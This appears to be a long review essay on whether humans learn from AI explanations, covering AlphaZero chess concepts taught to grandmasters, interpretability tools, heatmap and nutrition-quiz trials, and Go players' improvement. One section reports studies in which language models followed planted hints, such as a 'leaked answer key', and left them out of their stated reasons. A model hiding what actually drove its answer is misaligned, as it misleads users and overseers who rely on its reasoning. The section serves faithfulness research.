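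For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them could be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off from later points in the chosen line, which made it harder for an irrelevant vector to pass.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61% against the weaker. An idea that distinguishes the two versions probably emerged late in training.

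### Filtering the candidates

A vector found this way might stand for something every player knows, or it might fit only one position. So for each vector, Schut and colleagues searched for other positions where the same inequalities held. They used these positions, which they call prototypes, to check whether another network could learn the concept.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher, the finished version, in fewer than a fifth of those positions. It learned from some of the prototypes by distillation, and the researchers counted how often it picked the teacher's move in the others. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes could bring it to a level that AlphaZero took 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach.

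For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less. Students trained on a concept also got better at random positions, so some of what they learned applied beyond the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The next filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted a set of basic patterns from the activity in each collection. They then rebuilt each concept vector as closely as they could from each set:

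novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

If the errors are 0.30 and 0.10, the novelty score is 0.20. The researchers kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors left after earlier filtering. Together, the filters would reduce 1,000 candidates to about 17.

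A positive score shows that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits human games, but it doesn't prove that no person has the idea. Players may understand a plan well but rarely reach positions where it works. The grandmasters' descriptions of some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural" are useful evidence that the ideas were new to them.

In one position, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where a black pawn could attack it by moving to h6, and then moved it back to e3. The extra move helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. White can later give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White stands better in the resulting position, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

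### Four grandmasters before and after study

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names Vladimir Kramnik as one of them. Kramnik had co-written McGrath's study, so he already knew AlphaZero's play well.

Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first chose moves in four positions per concept, then studied the same positions with the continuations AlphaZero preferred, and finally chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. The researchers had randomly divided the positions between the two tests. They did not describe any concept or tell players which positions illustrated the same one. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

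| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

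The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Even if the individual gains were as similar as these counts allow, the standard error would be about 0.3. An average gain of 0.85 would then arise by chance about 2% of the time, and more often if the gains were less similar. The result is still encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

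The scoring also misses some of what the players knew. According to the 2023 version, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. They may have had the right idea and misjudged how well it worked. The scoring measures fidelity to AlphaZero. Although the program is far stronger than any person, the study didn't test whether the players won more games afterwards.

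### What else could have raised the scores

The players can't have improved by remembering answers, because the final positions were new. But they had practiced this kind of puzzle, and had learned from AlphaZero's answers that the natural move was often wrong. They could have improved just by becoming more willing to consider strange moves, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and argue that players at this level already look for surprising moves routinely. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

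Luck in how the puzzles were divided could also explain the result. Random division makes the two tests equally hard on average, but each test has only four positions per concept, so one or two easy ones can change the outcome.

A control group would have helped with both problems. Schut and colleagues ran a control in which networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no similar control for the grandmasters. Some grandmasters could have studied positions that AlphaZero played well but that didn't share a concept. If they had improved just as much, the concept vectors would have added nothing to ordinary study of a strong player's games.

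Very few world champions can be recruited, but the researchers could have used each player as their own control by testing them on four concepts and letting them study only two between the tests. A larger gain on those two than on the other two would be hard to attribute to practice or a general taste for strange moves. A clear answer would require several players and many more puzzles, because each comparison would otherwise rest on eight positions.

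Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and ask for a larger study. They chose top grandmasters because they thought only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn a new idea, and they suggest that other players may need a different kind of teaching. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a club player could learn the same ideas.

### Have the players been given an explanation?

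All four grandmasters studied only examples and AlphaZero's continuations, so the study can't measure the explanatory effect in its usual form. The concept vector determined which examples they saw. Its contribution would be how much more players learn from positions that share a vector than from equally good positions that don't.

Accounts of explanation disagree about this case. Omicini would count converting a vector into chess positions as an explanation. AlphaZero's continuations supply part of the reasoning that Nirenburg and colleagues require, because they show what the move makes possible, but they don't identify the feature all the positions share. Páez's view fits best, since a grandmaster might understand when to provoke a weakness without being able to put it into words.

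Chess players regularly learn from sets of puzzles on one theme, but a teacher can usually name the theme. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what their examples of a concept have in common. They compared the vector for the concept in the bishop puzzle with those of known concepts and found links to space (the area a side controls) and to recapturing pieces, which narrow down the concept's meaning but don't fully define it.

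Researchers could test whether the players had learned one idea or several unrelated tricks. They could ask a player to sort a mix of new positions from two concepts, or include positions where the plan looks suitable but fails. A player who has understood the bishop manoeuvre should avoid it when Black has no need to move the pawn. The published scores can't show this, because AlphaZero's concept applied in every test position.

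### Sparse autoencoders and language models

Language models cover far more subjects than chess, so researchers need to find many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_nd_n, with most of the a's equal to zero

For example, the activity (2, 2) can be written as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), or with just one direction as 2 × (1, 1) if the collection also contains (1, 1). Training rewards accurate sums that use few directions. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their Claude models, and when they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

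That example shows that a direction can affect what a model does, but later results raised doubts about the method. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, with different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their directions. If the directions were the model's own concepts, the two should have found mostly the same ones. In the same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found directions with interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A direction that seems meaningful may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

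Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found in 2025 that ordinary probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that such detection was the wrong use for them. They argued that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for, while a probe is the natural choice for a concept people can already label.

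Finding candidate concepts is only the first step in teaching them. Schut's filters discarded more than 98% of the vectors, and no comparable trial appears to have taught people concepts from a sparse autoencoder. A person who can label a direction has not necessarily learned from it, and often can label it only because they already knew the idea.

### Coining words for machine concepts

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so each needs new words for the other's concepts. They want these words to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be precise. Kim had also co-written both AlphaZero studies, and Schut's paper similarly argues that a truly new chess concept may need its own term.

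Researchers showed how to add a new word to a language model. The model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. They trained only the new word's list, leaving every other weight unchanged, until the word had the effect they wanted. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

This demonstration taught a model two words for things that people already understood. It didn't teach people a concept that only the model had, which is harder and is what matters for learning from machines. In a later paper from 2025, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe what their new words meant. Some descriptions relied on ordinary words that affected the model in ways no human reader would expect from their meaning. A person who learned the new word from such a description would learn the wrong meaning.

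The trial of the invented predicate p1 suggested that a new word alone may not help much. For the chess concepts, a fair test would give two groups of players the same example positions and tell only one group which positions share a name. Any advantage for that group would come from the name or from knowing that the positions belong together.

### Reading the words a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took the opposite approach and looked for concepts that a model can already put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the model's tendency to say each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. Leaving out a rescaling step, it gives the words these scores:

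scores = W · J · h

Here h is the layer's activity, J is a table of how changes in that layer affect the last layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn the last layer's activity into scores for words. J is an average over 1,000 texts. Averaging picks out activity that generally makes a word more likely, rather than activity that happens to do so in one sentence.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". They then replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither number appeared in the copied text.

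The swap in the sport experiment tests more than a probe does, because it changes the activity and checks whether the answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. When they swapped one concept's lens part for another's, the new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, adjusted to the same strength, the new concept reached the top five in 5% of trials.

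These results suggest that the lens can describe some of a model's reasoning more accurately than the model's written answer does. But it is poorly suited to concepts that people have no word for. In its basic form, it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. If a language model had a concept like AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, the lens might label it "weakness" or "king", which a grandmaster would find no more helpful than the links to space and recapture.

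The lens could be more useful for teaching people things that are known but hard to notice. In one example, it showed that a model had recognised a bug in some code, and in another that a model had identified a protein's function from its sequence. Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model could report, not what people could learn, so of all these methods only the one used with the four grandmasters has been tested with human learners. A trial of the lens could give two groups of programmers faulty code and the model's answer, and give one group the words from the lens as well. Both groups would then look for bugs in new code without help.

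## Trials of explanations that accompany a model's answers

The four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's positions to learn. Most people instead encounter a machine's explanation when a program answers a question and adds something to support the answer. A doctor, for example, might see a diagnosis with part of the scan highlighted. The highlight can improve her decision about that patient without teaching her anything, so researchers who want to measure learning have to test her on new cases without the program.

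### Highlights, contrasts and reasons in words

Explanations of single answers mostly take three forms. Highlighting marks the parts of an image or text that contributed to the answer. A contrast shows why the model gave one answer rather than another. For example, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) marks a region in each of two bird photographs and explains that if the first region looked like the second, the first bird would look more like a red-faced cormorant. Verbal explanations range from a single fact to the pages of reasoning that some language models write before they answer.

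A common way to highlight an image uses the last layers of an image network, where many detectors each give a value for every place in the picture. The heat at one place is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_nf_n

where f₁ is the first detector's value there and w₁ is how strongly that detector counts towards the category. Suppose two detectors have weights of 2 and −1. At the edge of a butterfly's wing their values are 3 and 0, which gives a heat of 6. On a leaf they are 0 and 4, which gives −4, so the wing glows and the leaf stays dark.

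Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, used such heatmaps to teach workers on Mechanical Turk. Some learned to tell apart five species of butterfly, some learned to recognise two eye conditions and healthy eyes in scans of the retina, and some learned three handwritten Chinese characters. Each learner guessed the category of 20 images and got the correct label after each guess. For some learners, the picture also alternated with its heatmap every half second. Everyone then classified 20 new images without labels or heatmaps. About 40 people took part in each version:

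| Teaching method | Butterflies | Eye scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, labels only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random images, labels and heatmaps | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Selected images, labels only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Selected images, labels and heatmaps | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

The difference between the first two rows is the explanatory effect, because those groups differed only in the heatmaps. It was about 2 percentage points for butterflies and 12 each for eye scans and characters. Assuming individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of each difference would be about 4.5 points. The gain for butterflies could then easily be due to chance, but the other two probably are not. The heatmaps may have helped less with butterflies because most people can already see that the wings matter, whereas a beginner has little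 idea where to look in a retinal scan.

In the last row, a program also chose which images to show, preferring typical ones with clear heatmaps. This worked best for eye scans but failed for the characters. Every learner in that group saw the same sequence, and its fourth image was an unusual example that most of them got wrong. They went on to do badly on that character, so a poorly chosen example can evidently keep a good explanation from helping. When Mac Aodha and colleagues based the selection on people's judgments of which characters looked alike, and rated the heatmaps by hand, the score rose to 65.4%.

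The evidence for contrasts is weaker. *SCOUT* (2020) describes a bird-identification trial in which learners who made a mistake saw a contrast between the right species and the one they had chosen, then took a test without help. It reports that this worked much better than telling learners only whether they were right. But according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), the trial had three conditions and only 26 participants, too few people to distinguish a moderate benefit from chance. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) found that people learned more from contrasts that compare corresponding parts, such as one beak with another. The researchers deliberately chose images that exaggerated their method's advantage in matching, so the benefit would probably be smaller with ordinary images.

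### The same explanation with and without the answer

Mac Aodha's learners had to give an answer before they saw a heatmap. Decision-support programs usually give the answer and the explanation together, and people may then read only the answer. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this with a nutrition quiz. Participants chose which of two meals contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned.

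The researchers scored learning as a share of the possible improvement:

learning = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. If the score falls, the formula divides the change by the "before" score instead.

Every participant met three conditions, each with different facts. In one, people learned only whether their answer was right. In another, they also read the relevant fact after answering. In the third, they got help from a "Meal Assistant", which they believed was an experimental AI system. The researchers had written its advice themselves and made sure it was always correct. What the assistant showed varied between the experiments:

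| Experiment | What the assistant showed | Improvement with its help | Learning from the assistant | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback | Learning from feedback and the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Answer and fact, before people chose | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| 2 (268 people) | Answer and fact, after a first choice that people could change | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
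| 3 (221 people) | The fact only, before people chose | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three designs helped people choose better at the time, but only the third taught them significantly more than right-or-wrong feedback did. If the assistant says only that avocados are a source of fat, people still have to look for the avocado and draw the conclusion. They can skip both steps if the assistant also names the meal.

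The result of the second experiment is harder to explain. People made their own choice before seeing the answer and the fact, much as they did with ordinary feedback, yet they learned about a third as much (0.121 against 0.354). Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their performance than to optional advice, or may simply accept or reject the recommended answer.

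The experiments compared each design with feedback but did not compare the designs directly with one another. Most people in the third experiment were paid workers, while most in the other two were volunteers, but repeating the third with only volunteers gave the same results. The screen in the third design also had arrows that pointed at the fact instead of the answer, which may have helped. The last question came within minutes of the help, so the experiments did not show how long the learning lasted. People who said they enjoy thinking hard learned more from the fact alone (0.388) than people who enjoy it less (0.255).

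People seem to accept a model's wrong answers partly because checking the explanation isn't always worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 people. How often people accepted a wrong answer depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and how much they were paid. The studies did not measure learning.

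An explanation that comes with an answer can still teach if it addresses a likely mistake. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a program that recommends exercises. A second model predicted what an average person would choose, and the explanation covered only the differences between that choice and the recommendation. Among 628 participants in five conditions, those who saw these contrasts improved their own skill significantly more than those who saw ordinary one-sided explanations. Contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative did only marginally worse, so it is unclear how much predicting people's mistakes helped.

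### Better with the machine, worse without it

In the nutrition quiz, a design that taught people improved their assisted performance about as much as two that did not. Trials with language models have found a larger gap between assisted performance and learning. In the best known, a 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) adds that a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

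Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss after about ten minutes of use. In their first experiment, adults worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, while people who had worked alone solved 74%. But the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers, so the rule removed more weak participants from the group without help and probably exaggerated the gap.

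The second experiment used a short test to select participants before any help was available. Among the 585 who remained, people who had been given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, while the others solved 77%. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). The people given the assistant also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

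| How people said they used the assistant | Number of people | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| Had no assistant | 277 | 77% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these figures don't show that asking for answers caused the low score. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but on only three easy problems, which can't distinguish able people from very able ones. Even if the way people used the assistant did cause the differences, the figures don't show that hints helped people learn, because those who asked for hints did about as well as people who had worked alone and seen the correct solution after each mistake.

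Other work from 2026 fits this pattern but can't establish causes. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's scores with AI systematically overestimated what they could do afterwards. People who had asked for help solved 3.42 items per minute when they later worked alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but those who asked may have been weaker to begin with. Bianchi, Zou and Zhou (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, looked at conversations about games in two studies with 139 and 111 people. Players did better alone later if the assistant had explained the current state of the game, and worse if it had told them the next move. This resembles the difference between Gajos and Mamykina's designs, although here the players' own questions influenced what the assistant said.

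*Beyond Scores* (2026) also reports an encouraging result for trainee teachers who used a program that assesses students. They took a test before and after, and their errors fell most in the group that saw explanations as well as the program's results. Large errors also became rarer. The researchers call this preliminary evidence. But in the longest of these studies, reported in *Verification Learning Theory*, people discussed doubtful claims with an AI for a month and judged them better during the conversations, while their unaided accuracy on new claims fell. The study had no comparison group, so the fall could also have come from boredom or harder claims.

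*When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Quan Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more capable models teach better. In the trial, 118 people each planned a solution with a model and then carried it out alone. Models with higher benchmark scores generally led to better solutions, with marked exceptions. Because people worked on the same problem they had just discussed, the trial measured whether they had understood a plan, not whether they could solve a new problem. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

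### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

To test whether a language model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer, researchers can add something to the question that is likely to change the answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with multiple-choice questions, adding a hint that pointed to one option. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 followed the hint, their explanations often left it out, and the share that mentioned it was as low as 25%.

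Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that write out a long passage of reasoning before a shorter visible answer. Young paired 498 difficult questions with six kinds of misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer from a supposedly leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the models chose the wrong option that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for telltale words, such as "professor" or "leaked".

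| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The answers did not mention the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Models mentioned the professor in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time, more often than any other hint. They mentioned the leaked information only in the reasoning 62.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B left the hint out of its answer after mentioning it in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases, and Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%. GPT-OSS-120B followed 819 hints and mentioned none of them in its answers.

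These percentages are rough. Some of the words, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear for unrelated reasons, especially in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. A model may also mention a hint without relying on it. And the 10,506 cases include any in which the model would have picked the same wrong option without the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, the result depended on the method of measurement. One automatic method classified 69.7% of the models' reasoning as honest about the hint, and another classified 82.6%.

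Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected solutions in which a model took an illogical shortcut and presented it as sound reasoning. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions in a separate conversation, it called a step illogical in all 13 that contained a confirmed error of this kind. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also objected to 40 of the other 56 solutions, so it may simply object to most solutions it is shown.

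### False accounts that teach and true ones that do not

A learner may not care why the model answered as it did. An explanation is a claim about the model, but it often also suggests something about the task, and either can be true when the other is false.

Suppose a network identifies Queen butterflies by the flower they sit on. The flower gives the right answer 90% of the time in the region where the network's photographs come from, but only 50% of the time in another region. A program then explains the network's answers by pointing to the white spots on the wings, which do mark the species but had no influence on the network. Learners who believe the program might get 95% right in both regions, while learners who were given the true explanation and relied on the flower would get 90% right in the first region and 50% in the second.

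The order reverses if the aim is to predict the network's answers. Learners who look at the flower match the network every time. If the other learners' mistakes are unrelated to the network's, they match it in 86% of cases at home (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10) and 50% in the other region. Which account is better depends on who needs it, as with REX's story about the dam.

The false account helps only because what it says about butterflies is true. Young's models had all chosen wrong options, so any argument for their answers must have contained an error. Incorrect explanations can do lasting harm. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which incorrect written explanations left people worse at recognising architectural styles when they later worked alone.

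Baer and colleagues' own trial shows how a true account can fail. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line contained one meaningful stretch, a peak for class A or a valley for class B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heatmap marked the stretch but did not reveal whether to look for a peak, a slope or something else. People predicted the AI's class for 20 lines with feedback and for another 20 without. In some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only part of it covered the right place:

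| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the perfectly placed heatmap, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, and many of the rest did little better than chance. The heatmap marked the right place, but people still had to work out what mattered there. Of the 23 who succeeded, 11 named the wrong rule or none. They may have had a skill they couldn't put into words, as Polanyi's examples suggest, or used a different rule that happened to work.

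People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect ones. The heatmap stayed on the screen during the test, so the trial measured how well people could use an explanation, not what they could do without it. Every group had a heatmap, so Baer and colleagues can't say whether the misplaced ones misled people or were just useless.

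### Machine students as graders

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tests explanations on models instead. A teacher model labels film reviews as positive or negative. One student model learns to reproduce the labels, as in distillation, and a second student also sees which words an explanation method has highlighted. Both then label new reviews without highlights. The value of the explanation is how much more often the second student agrees with the teacher than the first does.

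Removing the highlights before the student is tested keeps them from giving away the label. A useless method could mark the first tenth of the words in every positive review and the second tenth in every negative one. If the highlights stayed visible, a student could score 100% from their position alone. In Pruthi's test, a student trained on 1,000 reviews with these highlights agreed with the teacher 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% for one trained without highlights.

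The best of seven established methods highlighted the words with the highest attention weights, which the teacher calculates as it processes the text. It raised agreement to 93.9%. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the teacher's answers on altered versions of the text, gave 91.3%, about the same as no explanation. Attention highlights also did well with a student that had no attention mechanism, and the methods ranked fairly similarly across different kinds of student. This suggests that attention highlights did not come first only because training pushed the first student's own attention towards the highlighted words.

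The ranking did not hold for people. Pruthi and colleagues asked 30 online workers to study 40 reviews with the teacher's answers and highlights, then predict its answers to 20 more without highlights. The teacher had got half of the reviews wrong, so people couldn't succeed just by understanding the review. Workers who had seen random highlights did best, at 75% correct, compared with 69% for those who had seen attention highlights and 68% for those who had seen LIME's.

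None of these differences was significant, so the trial doesn't show that random highlights are better. It was also far too small to test whether the machine student's ranking holds for people. Random and attention highlights differed by only 3.3 points for the machine student, while the p-value for the same comparison in people (0.14) implies a standard error of about 4 points. Detecting a 3.3-point difference reliably in people would take more than 100 workers per group.

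There are good reasons to expect machines and people to differ. The machine student saw 1,000 reviews and its training forced it to use the highlights, while people saw 40 and could ignore the highlights, as many seem to have ignored the facts in the nutrition quiz. People can already read a review well, but they don't know the teacher's odd mistakes, and a few marked words may reveal little about those. The most helpful explanation for a machine could even be a list of all the teacher's weights, which Pruthi and colleagues had to exclude by allowing only forms that people can read.

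If an explanation improves a machine student's results, it contains usable information about the teacher. Researchers can therefore use machine students to discard weak methods before a human trial, though they may also discard a method that only people would understand. A machine student's gain is a more concrete measure than the model judges' ratings that failed to predict learning in the circuit trial, but neither measure can replace the human trial.

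More recent work applies similar tests to the reasons that language models give for their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asks other models to predict how a model will answer altered versions of a question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The explanations improved the predictions, so a model's stated reasons can be informative even if they sometimes leave out a cause. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives such a test to both people and model judges, a comparison needed to check the model judges. However, both papers test prediction of the model, and someone could become very good at that without getting better at the task.

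## What players and mathematicians learned from machines in practice

Records of tournament games can show what people learn from a machine over years of study, which most trials with human learners can't because they lasted an hour or less. Professional Go players have good reason to learn whatever a program can teach them, and they aren't allowed to use one during a match, so any improvement in their moves comes from their own skill. But players weren't randomly assigned to study with programs, so each finding may have other causes.

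### Go before and after superhuman programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In 2017, strong Go programs became available for anyone to download.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using up to 60 moves from each game. They scored each move with KataGo, a program that plays better than any person:

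quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

The win rates are KataGo's estimates. If its preferred move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

They also looked for the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in their collection. More than half of these moves came before move 10.

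The quality of players' moves had changed little for 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, even though new sequences become harder to find as the record of past games grows. The table compares the average quality of moves with that of ordinary moves before the programs arrived. The figures come from a statistical model that allows for differences between players and between stages of the game.

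| | Before superhuman programs | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

A gain of 0.60 points per move adds up to about 18 points over the 30 moves that each player makes in the first 60. A player who used to be level with an opponent would have a win rate of about 68% by move 60 if the opponent had not improved.

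Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs improved play partly by encouraging players to try new moves. New moves used to be clearly worse than others and are now almost as good. But at most one move in 60 counts as new, so their extra gain adds less than 0.01 points to the average. Nearly all the improvement came from other moves. Playing new moves early could still help if it leads to positions that players handle better, but the model doesn't test this.

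Because the model accounts for differences between players, the arrival of more talented professionals can't explain the rise. The long flat period before 2016 also makes gradual improvement in training an unlikely cause. The study can't rule out another sudden change that affected the whole profession at about the same time, although it is hard to think of one with such a large effect.

### Copying moves or learning from them

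Shin and colleagues tested whether memorising the programs' moves explained players' higher scores. They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the quality of the rest had still risen.

That test is weaker than it seems because it can show improvement in moves the player didn't copy even when those moves haven't changed. Suppose a player loses 10 points in one familiar position and 1 point in each of nine others, for an average loss of 1.9 points. The player then memorises KataGo's move for the first position and learns nothing else. The researchers leave that move out because it now matches KataGo's, so the average loss falls to 1 point, although the player still plays the other nine positions as before.

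Two other tests are more convincing. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any sequence in the collection, yet the quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose. Move quality also improved in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

Even in these tests, players can still copy what they have seen, because a new board position may contain a familiar corner. After AlphaGo's victory, many professionals began to invade corners much earlier than tradition recommended. A player can copy that idea in hundreds of new positions without knowing why it works, as with MYCIN's tetracycline rule. Researchers could look for positions where the surrounding stones make the early invasion a mistake, and check whether players avoid it there.

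*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) relates what Go players learned to what the programs let them see. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, so professionals had to guess the purpose of each one. Leela Zero, which anyone could download from October 2017, showed several candidate moves, with the estimated win rate and predicted continuation for each.

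The researchers used Leela Zero to score 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to March 2020. On average, a player's move gave up about 3.5 percentage points of win rate compared with the program's choice. This loss barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but fell markedly after Leela Zero's release. Most of the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves, with no clear improvement in the next 90.

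South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months. Professionals who were serving had little time to study and no powerful computers, so they provided a comparison group. Their play stayed about the same after October 2017, while players with access to the programs improved. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from something that also affected soldiers, such as a change in the rules.

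But besides lacking Leela Zero, soldiers could play in at most one tournament a month and were away from the study groups where professionals discuss new ideas. There were also far fewer of them, which made their monthly averages less precise, so the lack of a significant improvement is only weak evidence that they didn't improve.

The two programs also differed in how players could use them. DeepMind published a limited number of AlphaGo's games, while Leela Zero could analyse any position a player entered, so professionals could use it to find mistakes in their own games. This feedback might explain the improvement even if players learned nothing from the expected continuations. A fair test would let two groups enter the same positions, showing one group only the best move and the other the expected continuation as well.

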